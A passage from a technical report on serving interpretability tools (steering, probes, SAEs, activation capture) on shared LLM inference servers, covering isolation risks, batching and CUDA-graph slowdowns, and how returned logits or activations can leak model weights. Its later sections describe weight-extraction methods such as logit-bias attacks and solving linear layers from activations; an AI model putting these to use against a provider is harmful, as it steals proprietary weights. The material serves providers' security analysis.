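`SteerLogic` and `CosSim` are kernels, programs that run on the GPU. The first two lines give `SteerLogic` the vector to add and `CosSim` the vector and threshold for the test. `m.write` selects the write primitive, and the next two lines place the edit after the MLP in layers 15 to 23. (An ordinary Python range of `15:23` would stop at 22, but Blum and colleagues describe the edit as including layer 23.) `cond` attaches the test and places it after the MLP in layer 12.

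The compiler turns this program into calls at fixed points in the engine's code. During a forward pass, `CosSim` writes a yes or no for each token into this app's scratch area of GPU memory. `SteerLogic` reads that area at each later layer and adds the vector only for the tokens marked yes. If two apps act at the same layer, they run in the order the operator listed them.

Besides checking the order of tests and edits, the compiler rejects a program if it

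- uses a kernel that nobody has registered;
- leaves out an argument that the kernel requires, or supplies one of the wrong type;
- refers to a part of the model that the engine doesn't expose.

These checks catch an operator's mistakes in calling a kernel but don't examine what the kernel does once it runs. ORIGAMI comes with 15 kernels and lets developers add their own in Triton, a GPU programming language in which code computes its own memory addresses. A custom kernel with a wrong address could read or overwrite another app's scratch area, another client's KV cache or even the weights. According to Blum and colleagues, each app's own scratch space and buffers isolate its state even when several apps act at the same point in the model. That works when kernels use the right addresses, but none of the compiler checks they describe would stop a faulty kernel from reaching outside its own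 buffers.

ORIGAMI's handling of memory could also expose clients' data. Some apps, particularly SAEs, need large buffers. When such an app is idle, the runtime uses its memory for the KV cache, then reclaims it when a request needs the app. A page that held one client's cached tokens can therefore become part of an app's buffer. Unless the runtime clears the page first, a faulty or malicious app could read the cached data.

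This is acceptable if a company's own engineers write and review every app, but outside researchers can't try anything new without the operator's help. Even changing the refusal vector requires the operator to rebuild the app, because the program fixes the vector before serving begins. A provider could accept programs in ORIGAMI's language from clients and allow only the 15 standard kernels. But the program above is Python, so the provider would have to parse it as text and never execute it. The provider would also need a way to add apps to a running engine.

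### Layer numbers and vectors

A more restricted format contains only numbers. Neuronpedia's steering service works more or less this way. The format can do more than simple steering if the provider writes the code for it. For Llama-3.1-8B, a client could send the whole of conditional refusal as data:

```
test:  layer 12, condition vector (4,096 numbers), threshold
edit:  layers 15 to 23, refusal vector (4,096 numbers)
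```

The request contains 8,192 numbers for the vectors and four for the settings, or about 16 kilobytes at two bytes each. In a few lines of code, the provider can check that the layers exist, the test comes before the edit, each vector has the right length, and every number is finite and below some limit. The provider doesn't have to guess what the request will do when it runs, because the provider has already written all the code that can run.

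This format is limited to the operations the provider anticipated. The three-neuron edit needs only five numbers (the layer, the three neurons and the value 10), but none of Neuronpedia's three ways of applying a vector sets a neuron to a fixed value, so someone would first have to add that operation to the server. Steering alone is varied enough to be difficult to support. According to Blum and colleagues, EasySteer, a steering framework for vLLM, has a fast mode that supports only some kinds of steering and uses a much slower mode for the rest.

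A provider with a restricted request format could add operations as researchers ask for them, each a small piece of code that its own engineers write and review once. This works well for established methods, like steering and probes, but badly for exploratory research, in which a researcher may try twenty variations in an afternoon and discard most of them.

### Petals

Petals keeps the experiment on the client's machine, so the request format does not need to express it. It divides an open-weight model's layers among volunteers' servers, an arrangement Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compare to BitTorrent. The client sends its token embeddings to the servers, which pass them through the layers and return the final activations. The client then converts these activations into token probabilities.

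Edits run on the client's machine, so they can use any code, including probes or SAEs that the user wants to keep private. The servers only run ordinary layers on vectors.

However, this freedom applies only to the residual stream, since that is what the servers pass along. The three-neuron edit acts on values inside an MLP, which the client never receives. The client could run that layer itself, but it would need a copy of the layer's weights, which is inconvenient with an open-weight model and impossible with a closed one.

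Long prompts also make the traffic heavy. An 8,000-token prompt on Llama-3.1-8B has about 66 MB of activations at each layer:

8,000 tokens × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 66 MB

Over a link of 60 MB per second, like the one Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues used in their comparison, sending this to the client and back takes about 2.2 seconds. Conditional refusal edits nine layers, so without compression its transfers would add roughly 20 seconds to prompt processing. With NDIF, the activations can stay on the server, and the client receives only the result it requested, such as the difference between two tokens' scores.

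In a swarm of volunteers, the client has to trust the servers too, because anyone who runs a server can record the activations that pass through it or return false ones. If a single company ran the same protocol on its own machines, clients would not have to trust volunteers, but the company would have to send raw activations to every client that wanted to make edits.

### What each design leaves open

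| Design | What the client sends | What the server runs | What the client can express | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervention graph (2025) | A graph of tensor operations | Permitted operations, interleaved with the model | Most experiments that use hooks, including gradients | Memory exhaustion, bugs in permitted operations, modules called on chosen inputs |
| nnsight and NDIF (late 2026) | Python source | The client's code, in the model's process or a separate one | Nearly anything in Python | All of the above, and on weakly isolated servers theft of weights or other users' data |
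| ORIGAMI | A choice of installed apps | Apps that the operator compiled | Only what the operator installed | Faulty custom kernels, leaks between apps, memory pressure on the KV cache |
| Fixed parameters | Layer numbers, vectors and strengths | The provider's own edit function | Only edits that the provider has built | Extreme values, too many large vectors, bugs in the edit function |
| Petals | Embeddings and edited activations | Unmodified layers | Any edit to the residual stream | Heavy traffic, layers called on chosen inputs, dishonest servers |

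A request can exhaust a GPU's memory without any bug or forbidden operation. Suppose a client's graph multiplies every pair of neurons in one MLP of Llama-3.1-8B, which is a legitimate way to look for neurons that fire together. For each token, this produces 14,336 × 14,336 numbers, or 411 MB at two bytes each. A prompt of 200 tokens needs 82 GB, more than an 80 GB GPU has. A researcher could do this accidentally by forgetting to average over tokens first.

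A graph's memory use is easier to predict than that of Python code, because a server can work out the size of every result before running anything. NNsight already uses a PyTorch feature that calculates tensors' shapes without their contents, to help researchers find mistakes on their own machines. A server could do the same calculation and refuse any graph that needs too much memory. It can't do this reliably for arbitrary Python, whose memory use may depend on values that exist only once the code runs, so it would have to set a memory limit and stop any code that reached it.

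Bugs in permitted operations are harder to rule out. Each of the 217 operations that NNsight supports has its own code for handling odd shapes, empty tensors and mixed number formats, and most of that code was written for users who had no reason to attack their own machines. A provider that keeps its weights secret would do better to start with the few operations that common methods need, such as adding, multiplying, slicing and averaging, and add others when researchers can show a use for them.

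Calling modules on chosen inputs is a different problem, because valid requests that the server carries out correctly can reveal a module's weights. nnsight's documentation includes an example of the logit lens, a standard and useful technique that applies the final normalisation and output matrix to an activation from partway through the model. The result shows which token the model would predict if it skipped the remaining layers. But a client that can run a module on an activation can usually run it on any vector, and with enough well-chosen vectors it can work out the weights.

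A provider could offer the logit lens as a fixed operation that accepts only activations the model has just computed. That would help if clients could only read activations, but clients who could also replace them could insert a vector of their choice just before the operation reads it.

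## How do hooks and activation edits slow a batched server?

Even a harmless hook can slow a batched server. Serving engines are fast because they rely on several assumptions about the forward pass, and a hook usually breaks at least one of them. All requests in a batch move through the layers together, so the hook delays every client in the batch, not just the one who requested it.

### Why providers batch requests

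An engine handles a request in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt, and during decoding it produces the answer one token at a time. At each decoding step, the GPU has to read all the model's weights from its memory, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic.

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters, at two bytes each, runs on eight H100 GPUs. Each GPU can read 3.35 TB per second from its memory, so together they read 26.8 TB per second. One decoding step takes at least

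140 GB ÷ 26.8 TB/s ≈ 5.2 ms

With one request, the server produces one token per 5.2 ms step, or about 190 tokens per second. With 64 requests, it still reads the weights once per step, so it produces 64 tokens in the same time, or about 12,000 per second.

The real gain is somewhat smaller because the server must also read each request's KV cache. In Llama-3.1-70B the cache takes about 328 kilobytes per token, so 64 conversations of 2,000 tokens add 42 GB of reads to every step. Each step then takes 6.8 ms, and the server produces about 9,400 tokens per second, still about 50 times what it produces for a single request.

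*Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a median decoding step of 6.70 ms for Qwen2.5-7B on an H100. Its fitted curve puts a step with no tokens at 6.68 ms, so nearly all of the time goes on work that the requests share. A step used 2.66 joules with one request and 9.15 joules with 256, so each token in the larger batch took about 1/74 as much energy.

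A provider that gives each client a private copy of the model, as Anthropic's Garçon usually did for its researchers, loses most of the benefit of batching. In the idealised example, a server with one client produces less than 2% of its possible output. Serving 64 clients at full speed would take 512 GPUs instead of eight.

### Applying an edit to the right rows

Continuous batching assumes that every row of the activation table gets the same treatment, whereas an edit should touch only its own client's rows.

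vLLM-Lens, a plugin for vLLM from a UK government code repository, solves this with the engine's own records. According to Cooney's *vLLM-lens*, the plugin looks up where each request's tokens begin and which request they belong to, then applies each operation only to that slice. Take the earlier table of six rows, with a four-token prompt and two single tokens from other clients. The boundaries are 0, 4, 5 and 6, so the first client owns rows 0 to 3, and an edit to that client's last token goes to row 3.

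If a layer's weights are spread over several GPUs, each GPU has its own copy of the residual stream. vLLM-Lens has to make an edit on every GPU to keep the copies identical, but it needs to save activations from only one.

ORIGAMI uses its table of bits instead of slices, whose lengths change from step to step. Before each step, the runtime writes the bits to the same place in GPU memory, and this consistency matters for CUDA graphs.

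Both repairs need little computation. Tools that attempt neither, and process requests singly or in fixed batches, lose far more throughput. *EasySteer* (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) compares its framework with two older steering libraries, repeng and pyreft, by steering all 28 layers of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 GPU. For long answers, one request at a time, EasySteer produced 57 tokens per second, repeng 35 and pyreft 28. With many requests, EasySteer produced 7,074, repeng 317 and pyreft 653. EasySteer's advertised speedup of 10.8 to 22.3 times comes mostly from vLLM's handling of batches, since EasySteer was only 1.6 to 2 times as fast as the other libraries on single requests.

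### Losing the CUDA graph

Without a CUDA graph, the CPU launches each kernel in a forward pass separately. Suppose each of the 80 layers in the idealised model needs 15 kernels and each launch takes the CPU 10 microseconds. The CPU would then spend 12 ms per step on 1,200 launches. The GPUs can work on earlier kernels while the CPU launches later ones, so the step takes about as long as the slower of the two. The step would take about 12 ms instead of 5.2 ms, and all 64 clients would get their tokens at less than half the speed.

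A CUDA graph removes most of this overhead, but it requires the operations, tensor shapes and memory addresses to stay fixed. As *Depth-adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching* (2026) explains, only the values in the tensors may change between replays. Engines therefore record graphs for a set of batch sizes and pad smaller batches to fit. In an example from *CoRun* (2026), a batch of 31 tokens gets one dummy token so it can use the graph for 32.

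Replays skip Python hooks, and attaching a hook before the engine records the graph doesn't help much. The hook's Python code runs only once, during recording, and its GPU operations become part of the graph. Every later request follows the branch that an `if` statement took during recording. If the condition depends on a value from the GPU, recording fails.

The simplest fix is eager execution, in which the engine runs without the graph and launches every kernel from the CPU. Blum and colleagues measured the slowdown on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, running on two A100 GPUs, with a plain vLLM baseline for each tool. Steering a single layer increased inter-token latency, the average wait between one token of an answer and the next, by 154% in NNsight and 443% in TransformerLens, another interpretability library. ORIGAMI, which keeps the graph, increased it by 1.2%.

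Slower launches explain only part of the lost throughput. Across the steering and probing tests, the two eager tools increased inter-token latency by 154% to 494% and reduced total throughput by 85% to 99.8%. With batches of the same size, even a 494% increase in latency would have reduced throughput by only about 83%. The rest of the loss presumably comes from running fewer requests together, which sharply reduces throughput, as the batching arithmetic shows.

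A less drastic repair splits the graph into pieces and runs Python between them. SGLang has had a general mechanism for this since 2026. LMSYS's *Advanced CUDA Graph Techniques in SGLang* (2026) describes how it works:

1. A developer marks a function that the graph can't contain.
2. During recording, the engine ends the current piece of the graph at that function, runs the function normally and starts a new piece.
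3. On every replay, the function runs again, and the engine copies its result to the address where the next piece expects it.

The engine doesn't need to analyze the code inside the marked function, so in principle the function could be a hook. LMSYS developed the mechanism for operations such as attention during prefill, where prompts vary too much in length for one recording to cover them easily. *DeltaServe* (2026) notes that vLLM and SGLang both use piecewise graphs for prefill and a full graph for decoding.

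Splitting the graph can add fairly little time. LMSYS timed prefill for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on four GB300 GPUs with one request at a time. A full graph was 1.93 times as fast as eager execution and a split graph was 1.70 times as fast, so prefill took about 14% longer with the split graph than with the full one. EasySteer also has a mode that splits the graph, and Blum and colleagues found that it reduced throughput by up to 39%. Their test included decoding, whose steps are much shorter than prefill, so each pause for Python takes up a larger share of the time.

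### Recording the edit inside the graph

The best fix is to include the edit in the recording. Adding a steering vector to one token in Llama-3.1-8B takes 4,096 additions, about a hundred-thousandth of the roughly 436 million arithmetic operations the preceding layer performs on that token. Most of the measured 1.2% slowdown probably comes from starting an extra kernel and moving the activations in and out of memory.

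ORIGAMI's apps are kernels that never wait for the CPU, so the engine can record them with the rest of the model. Blum and colleagues tested nine apps on models from 8 to 123 billion parameters and found that throughput fell by an average of 1.84%. They found similar overhead in EasySteer's fast mode, which records simple edits in the same way but excludes conditional steering.

A server that uses CUDA graphs can still let clients choose their own vectors. It can reserve a buffer at a fixed address, write each client's vector there before the step, and have the recorded kernel add it. ORIGAMI fixes the vector in advance, but CUDA graphs don't require this. One advantage of sending edits as numbers is that they change only stored values, which the graph allows, whereas new code changes the recorded operations.

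New operations require recording the CUDA graphs again, which is slow. Blum and colleagues found that restarting vLLM took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for larger models such as Qwen3-32B, with CUDA graphs taking about 70% of the time. *Foundry* (2026), a paper on fast server startup, also identifies graph capture as the main bottleneck once other delays are fixed. During a restart, nobody gets any tokens, and unfinished requests lose their KV caches. A researcher who tried twenty variations in an afternoon would take the server down for a total of 9 to 20 minutes.

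ORIGAMI avoids restarts by recording all its apps in advance and switching off the unused ones in the graph, which takes microseconds. With six apps running on Llama-3.1-8B, throughput was 9.7% below plain vLLM. Throughput recovered as the apps were switched off one by one, and the inactive apps did not measurably reduce it.

Some steering methods also add computation that better engineering cannot remove. *Beyond Steering Vector* (2026) compares fixed vectors, which add negligible overhead, with methods that use a second neural network to produce the edit. One of these, HyperSteer, made prefill take more than three times as long but added no overhead per generated token, because it computes its vector once. The paper's own method, FLAS, adds less overhead during prefill but computes a new edit for every token.

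### Getting attention scores out of FlashAttention

With a 16,384-token prompt, each attention head has 16,384 × 16,384 scores, which take up 537 MB at two bytes each. Storing all the scores for the 32 heads in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B would take about 17 GB. To avoid this, FlashAttention, the fast attention routine in vLLM and SGLang, processes the earlier tokens in blocks and keeps only running totals.

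The server could compute the attention scores a second time. Blum and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 16,000-token prompts and 2,000-token answers, and it increased inter-token latency by 22.7%. FlashInspect, their modified version of FlashAttention, increased it by only 4.9%.

FlashInspect has less overhead because it keeps only scores above a threshold τ. A token's final score is its exponentiated raw score divided by the sum of these exponentiated scores over all tokens, which isn't complete until the routine reaches the last block. But the running sum never decreases, so a token whose share of it is already below τ will stay below τ, and the routine can safely discard it.

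Suppose τ is 0.25 and three tokens, each in its own block, have exponentiated scores of 4, 1 and 15:

| Token | Score | Running sum | Share so far | Kept for now? | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | Yes | 0.20 |
| Second | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | No | 0.05 |
| Third | 15 | 20 | 0.75 | Yes | 0.75 |

A second, smaller kernel then calculates the final shares of the kept tokens and discards the first one. Because the shares add up to one, at most 1/τ tokens can pass. With τ at 0.01, each head stores at most 1.6 million scores for the long prompt instead of 268 million.

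This suits methods that look for strong attention, but methods that also need the weak scores still have to recompute them. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes another approach, used by IBM's vLLM Hook plugin. The plugin saves the model's queries and keys, then uses them to calculate the scores for selected heads afterwards. The paper's example for detecting prompt injection uses 41 heads and only the last token's query, so each head needs one row of 16,384 scores for the long prompt instead of the whole table.

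### Fused operations

Engines also save time by fusing several consecutive operations into a single kernel. The intermediate values stay in the processor's fast local storage and never reach GPU memory. A hook that needs one of those values forces the engine to split the fused kernel so it can write the value to GPU memory.

Blum and colleagues acknowledge that some of their apps inevitably split a fused kernel. ORIGAMI can't yet restore the kernel while such an app is inactive, so the split continues to slow the server. The slowdown is local, and hooks on values that the engine already writes to memory, such as those at most points on the residual stream, avoid it.

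Splitting a kernel can also change the model's answers, even if the hook only reads activations. *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B. Most hooks left the output bit-for-bit identical, but hooks on attention queries and keys changed it when the model ran in 16-bit precision. A fused kernel can keep intermediate values in 32 bits, while a hook makes the engine round them to 16 bits before continuing. The differences are small, but a researcher who compares runs with and without such a hook may see effects that come only from rounding.

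### Memory that the KV cache would have used

After loading the weights, an engine normally gives most of the remaining GPU memory to the KV cache, because a larger cache lets more requests run together. Anything a hook keeps on the GPU leaves less memory for the cache and so makes the batches smaller.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) show the slowdown most clearly. An SAE with 131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B needs an encoder of 4,096 × 131,072 weights, or about 537 million. That is about 7% as many as the whole model has, and the GPU has to read them at every step along with the model's own weights. Across four models, Blum and colleagues found that an SAE on one layer increased inter-token latency by 2.6% to 9.1%. SAEs on five layers increased it by 13.5% to 42.8% and reduced throughput by up to 29.9%.

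One experiment separated the slowdown caused by computation from the slowdown caused by memory use. It ran five SAEs on Llama-3.1-70B across four A100s, and the SAEs took up 11.5 GB on each GPU. The prompts and answers were 6,000 tokens each, chosen to put pressure on the KV cache. Switching off the SAEs' kernels increased the rate of completed requests by 12%. Giving their memory back to the cache increased it by another 20%, as the number of simultaneous requests rose from about 35 to 50. On a server with long conversations, the memory an SAE holds, even when idle, can therefore reduce throughput more than its computation does.

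Moving memory between the SAEs and the cache is awkward because CUDA graphs need fixed addresses. ORIGAMI gives each its own fixed range of addresses and moves the physical memory behind them. When it switches the SAEs back on, it has to free memory by interrupting some requests. In the test it interrupted 15, whereas a simpler method would have interrupted them all.

Saved activations compete for the same memory. vLLM's own extraction feature imitates speculative decoding, in which a small draft model proposes tokens for the large one to check. Schmitt-Ulms explains that vLLM sends the activations to a dummy draft model, which only stores them in its own KV cache. The existing cache code then manages them.

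This reuse takes up memory. For Qwen3-8B, the ordinary cache needs about 147 kilobytes per token, and saving activations from four layers adds 33, so the same memory holds about 18% fewer tokens. IBM's *vLLM.hook* reports that its plugin avoids this overhead and gives numerically equivalent activations, though this is IBM's own comparison.

According to vLLM's *Hidden State Extraction*, operators who use the feature also have to disable chunked prefill, which divides a long prompt into pieces so that other clients don't wait for all of it. Luo and colleagues recorded a step that processed a 7,142-token prompt in 158 ms, almost 24 times as long as an ordinary decoding step. Without chunking, the other clients in the batch wait that long for their next token.

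The first version paused to write each file, while the current one writes in the background with eight threads by default. It can now save activations for both the prompt and the answer.

### Moving activations off the GPU

In ordinary serving, very little data has to leave the GPU at each step, so the link to the host computer isn't a bottleneck. Activation capture can make it one. *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (Desai, Huang and Zhu, 2026) calculates that 1,500 tokens from a model with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers take about 2 GB, for one type of activation per layer.

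At the idealised rate of 12,000 tokens per second, a similar model would produce about 16 GB of such activations every second. The links from eight GPUs can carry that, but the data would fill a one-terabyte disk in about a minute. Prefill processes tokens much faster than decoding, so it strains the links even more.

Early tools slowed the server further by copying synchronously, so the model had to wait for each copy to finish. DMI-Lib, Yu and colleagues' system, instead uses a ring buffer, a fixed area of GPU memory that it fills from start to end and then reuses. Each hook is a small GPU operation that copies an activation into the buffer and lets the model continue. A background thread on the CPU empties the buffer and matches each activation to its request. Because no Python runs at the hook, the engine can record the copying in its CUDA graph.

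Yu and colleagues tested Qwen3-1.7B with and without the buffer. Capturing activations slowed prefill by 1.4% and decoding by 5.1% with the buffer, and by 21.6% and 63.7% without it. Nearly all of the extra time was spent on computation, which suggests the cause was losing the CUDA graph rather than slow copying.

The buffer can't help if activations arrive faster than the link can carry them. With 325 hooks during prefill, including attention patterns, DMI-Lib's overhead reached 575% to 726%, and larger buffers only postponed the slowdown. PyTorch hooks were only a little worse, at 807%. DMI-Lib can capture from only some of the requests, which reduced the overhead from 692% to 56% in one test but leaves the data incomplete.

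A server can avoid most of this traffic by processing activations on the GPU. A probe turns thousands of numbers into one score, and Blum and colleagues note that such results usually take a few bytes per request. ORIGAMI sends these results to the CPU between steps, when the engine already communicates with the CPU.

### Why LoRA adapters are easier to batch

Engines can already serve many customised versions of a model at once. Each client has a LoRA adapter, a small pair of matrices A and B, and the server calculates

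y = Wx + BᵢAᵢx

for client i. Everyone shares the large matrix W, and one kernel looks up the right Aᵢ and Bᵢ for each row. The adapters contain different numbers, but the server does the same thing with all of them. Hooks can differ in what they calculate, where they act and when, so Blum and colleagues argue that the machinery for selecting adapters isn't enough for them.

That is true of hooks in general, but plain steering fits the LoRA pattern well. The server computes h + vᵢ, where vᵢ is client i's steering vector, or zeros if that client isn't steering. For one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors of 10,000 clients would take only 82 MB. For a provider that already serves LoRA adapters, steering should be a small addition, at least in terms of speed.

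### Why the measurements differ

Most of these numbers come from developers who measured their own systems, and the rest mostly come from developers of competing ones. The models, hardware and baselines also differ:

| Tool and task | Model and hardware | Baseline | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| EasySteer, one vector at every layer | 1.5B model, A6000 | vLLM | 6.5–12.3% lower throughput |
| EasySteer in eager mode, four steering methods, tested by Blum and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, two A100s | vLLM with CUDA graphs | 56–82% lower throughput |
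| vLLM-Lens, saving one layer | OPT-30B, one GPU | vLLM | About 20% slower |
| DMI-Lib, processing a fixed dataset | Three models from 4B to 14B, H100 | Hugging Face's library | 0.4–6.8% overhead |
| DMI-Lib, answering live requests | The same models | vLLM | About 6% overhead at moderate load |
| vLLM Hook's early version, tested by Yu and colleagues | The same models | vLLM | 5–8 times the time per token |

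The two EasySteer rows seem to contradict each other, and the most likely explanation is the baseline. A 1.5-billion-parameter model takes about 3 GB, and an A6000 reads 768 GB per second, so a single request could in theory get about 250 tokens per second. Xu and colleagues' plain vLLM produced only 68, which is about what one would expect if it also ran without CUDA graphs. In that case, their comparison couldn't measure the slowdown from losing the graphs, and both results can be correct. A provider that already uses graphs should then expect something closer to Blum and colleagues' figure for eager mode.

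DMI-Lib's two figures have different baselines too. Hugging Face's library is slower than vLLM, so the same delay is a smaller percentage of its running time. In the live test, which is more relevant to a provider, DMI-Lib added less than 10% to the time per token at up to 16 requests per second.

vLLM-Lens's developers tested it by extracting activations while the model completed 1,000 prompts, on the same computing cluster where they had tuned the plugin. vLLM-Lens was 10.6 times as fast as the version of nnsight for vLLM that they tested. A later development version of nnsight matched it on one GPU but was still 1.9 times slower on four.

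vLLM Hook has also changed since Yu and colleagues tested it. The version they used copied activations synchronously and prevented the engine from replaying its graphs. Even at one request per second, clients waited 10 to 15 times as long for their first token as with plain vLLM. Version 1, from November 2026, keeps CUDA graphs by default and leaves eager hooks as an option. Ko and colleagues describe its effect on decoding as small, so the old figures probably no longer apply.

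Desai and colleagues' tool for tracing Llama-3.1-8B was up to 41 times as fast as an older method, reaching 20 to 25 tokens per second on four A6000s. The speedup looks large because the baseline was weak: the older method repeated the forward pass for each layer and ran at only 0.6 tokens per second. The caption of their table comparing speeds across models still contains an instruction to replace dummy values with measured results, so that table needs checking before anyone relies on it.

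Very small differences in speed mean little in these tests. Blum and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B ran slightly faster with some apps than without them, and traced this to a change in memory layout.

### Which losses are inherent

The largest slowdowns came from early tools that processed requests one at a time, launched every kernel from the CPU or waited for every copy. Reading an activation or adding a vector requires none of these. ORIGAMI, DMI-Lib and EasySteer's fast mode each avoid the delays that would affect the operations they support, and their remaining overhead is usually a few per cent.

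Other overhead comes from what the client wants to compute. An SAE adds weights that the GPU has to store and read. Raw activations use memory and bandwidth in proportion to the number of tokens, layers and activation types. A provider can reduce this overhead by offering fewer SAEs or returning summaries, but better software can't eliminate it.

The slowdown from running new client code is harder to classify. The engine can't record operations it hasn't seen, so it has to pause to record them, split the graph or run without a graph. A provider could limit the slowdown for ordinary clients by keeping a separate copy of the model for researchers and running that copy eagerly. In the idealised example, with 12 ms per step, 64 researchers sharing that copy would together get about 5,300 tokens per second. This is less than half of what the server could produce with CUDA graphs, but 28 times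 what it would produce for a single researcher with a private copy.

On these numbers, giving each researcher a private copy costs far more than the hooks themselves.

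## What do returned activations reveal about the model and its users?

A provider that runs no client code can still lose weights or private text through the numbers it sends back. Activations contain far more of these numbers than text does. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and activations of 8,192 numbers:

log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits for one token of output

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits for one activation in 16-bit format

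One activation can hold at most as much information as about 7,700 tokens of text. The model computes one after each of its 80 layers for every token, though activations from neighbouring layers share much of their information. An activation depends only on the weights and the text so far, so a client that knows the text can use activations to learn about the weights, and anyone who has the weights can use activations to learn about the text.

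### Stealing the output matrix from token scores

Researchers have extracted weights from commercial models without seeing any activations. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used only OpenAI's public API, with the company's permission, to recover the output matrix of its ada and babbage models. This matrix turns the final activation into a score for each token.

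The attack works because token scores vary less freely than they seem to. Imagine a tiny model with four tokens and a final activation of two numbers, a and b. Its output matrix might produce these scores:

(a, b, a + b, 2a − b)

The client sees four scores per prompt, but the first two determine the other two. Once it has the scores for two unrelated prompts, it can write the scores for any other prompt as a weighted sum of them.

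The same is true of a real model. If the final activation g has d numbers, every score vector Wg lies in a space of at most d dimensions, even if the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. A client can send random prompts until each new score vector is a weighted sum of earlier ones. The number of prompts needed to reach that point is d, the width of the model. On Pythia-1.4B, an open-weight model, this took 2,048 prompts, which matches the model's actual width.

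The scores also reveal the output matrix W, up to an unknown d × d matrix G. The client gets WG instead of W, because a model with output matrix WG and final activation G⁻¹g would produce the same scores.

OpenAI's API returned only the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, but it also let clients add a bias to chosen tokens' scores. Carlini and colleagues added a large bias B to four tokens at a time, which pushed them into the top five alongside the usual favourite, R. If y is a returned log-probability and z an original score, then for each boosted token i

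zᵢ − z_R = yᵢ − y_R − B

Repeating this for the whole vocabulary gives a complete score vector, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. The costs were low:

| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimated) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimated) |
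| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimated) |

OpenAI confirmed all five widths and asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish the last two. In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) separately estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, for less than $1,000. They also point out that clients could use the same method to check whether a provider has changed its model.

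The output matrix holds a small share of a large model's weights, about 1.5% in Llama-3.1-70B. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the attack to deeper layers and no immediate practical harm from an attacker recovering this one.

After researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. One defence the researchers had suggested was to refuse requests that use both biases and log-probabilities, since having both makes the attack ten times cheaper. But a client who can set biases can still recover the scores when the probabilities are hidden. The client raises a token's bias until the model picks it, and the bias required reveals the gap between that token's score and the top token's. The best version of this attack needed 3.7 queries per score.

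In *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition*, Chen and Gong (2026) use biases to recover the constant that the earlier attacks couldn't. Computers store larger numbers more coarsely, so in 32-bit format, for example, the gap between neighbouring numbers doubles at 16. If adding a bias pushes a score past such a boundary, the rounding changes, which can change which token is chosen. The client can therefore work out the score's size from the chosen tokens alone. The method worked on all 128 test inputs for Qwen3-0.6B in each of three serving engines, including vLLM and SGLang. In a separate test on a small model, Chen and Gong recovered the whole output matrix, again up to an unknown mixing matrix, without seeing any probabilities.

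### Seeing both sides of a linear layer

Activations from inside the network can reveal weight matrices much more directly. A linear layer computes Y = XW, where each row of X is one token's input and the matching row of Y is that token's output. A client that receives both X and Y has a set of linear equations in which only W is unknown.

With two inputs and one output, suppose the input (1, 2) gives 8 and the input (3, 1) gives 9. Then

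w₁ + 2w₂ = 8

3w₁ + w₂ = 9

so w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3. Two inputs were enough because neither is a multiple of the other. In general, the client needs as many independent inputs as each input has numbers. If X is square and its rows are independent, W = X⁻¹Y. There is no unknown G, because the client sees the real inputs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, the input to `down_proj` has 14,336 numbers, so a client could solve for all 59 million weights from the matrix's inputs and outputs at 14,336 tokens, if those inputs are linearly independent. Two prompts of 8,000 tokens would be enough. The client would receive 528 MB of activations and recover a 117 MB matrix. If the server returned the inputs and outputs of every matrix in all 32 layers, the same tokens would be enough to recover them all, from about 64 GB of activations.

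A real attack would need more data than this calculation suggests. Similar tokens produce similar activations, and some neurons are rarely active, so many of the equations would nearly repeat one another. Solving nearly identical equations magnifies rounding errors, which can reach 0.4% per number in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Extra tokens would help average out these errors. If the weights are stored in a coarse format, the client could also round each estimate to the nearest value that format allows.

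Clients who can choose the inputs have an easier task. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) gives an algorithm for a single attention layer with one head:

1. Send each unit vector (a one in one position, zeros elsewhere) as a one-token prompt. The token can attend only to itself, so each output is one row of the value matrix.
2. Send one prompt containing a zero vector and all the unit vectors. The outputs are weighted averages of rows the client now knows, so it can solve for the attention weights.
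3. Take logarithms of ratios of those weights to get the matrix that determines attention.

The last step is sensitive to errors. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) identifies a similar problem in its method, which must invert a function that flattens at both ends, so the queries must keep the attention weights in a stable range. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) extends exact recovery to several heads and to a complete one-layer transformer, assuming exact outputs. These results do not carry over to a deep network unless the client can run one layer at a time on vectors of its choice. Petals and services that let clients call modules allow something close to this.

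### What the residual stream hides

A service that returns only the residual stream gives the client much less information about the weights. The client can subtract the stream before a layer from the stream after it, but the difference is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs. Both functions are nonlinear, so the client can't solve for their weights with linear algebra.

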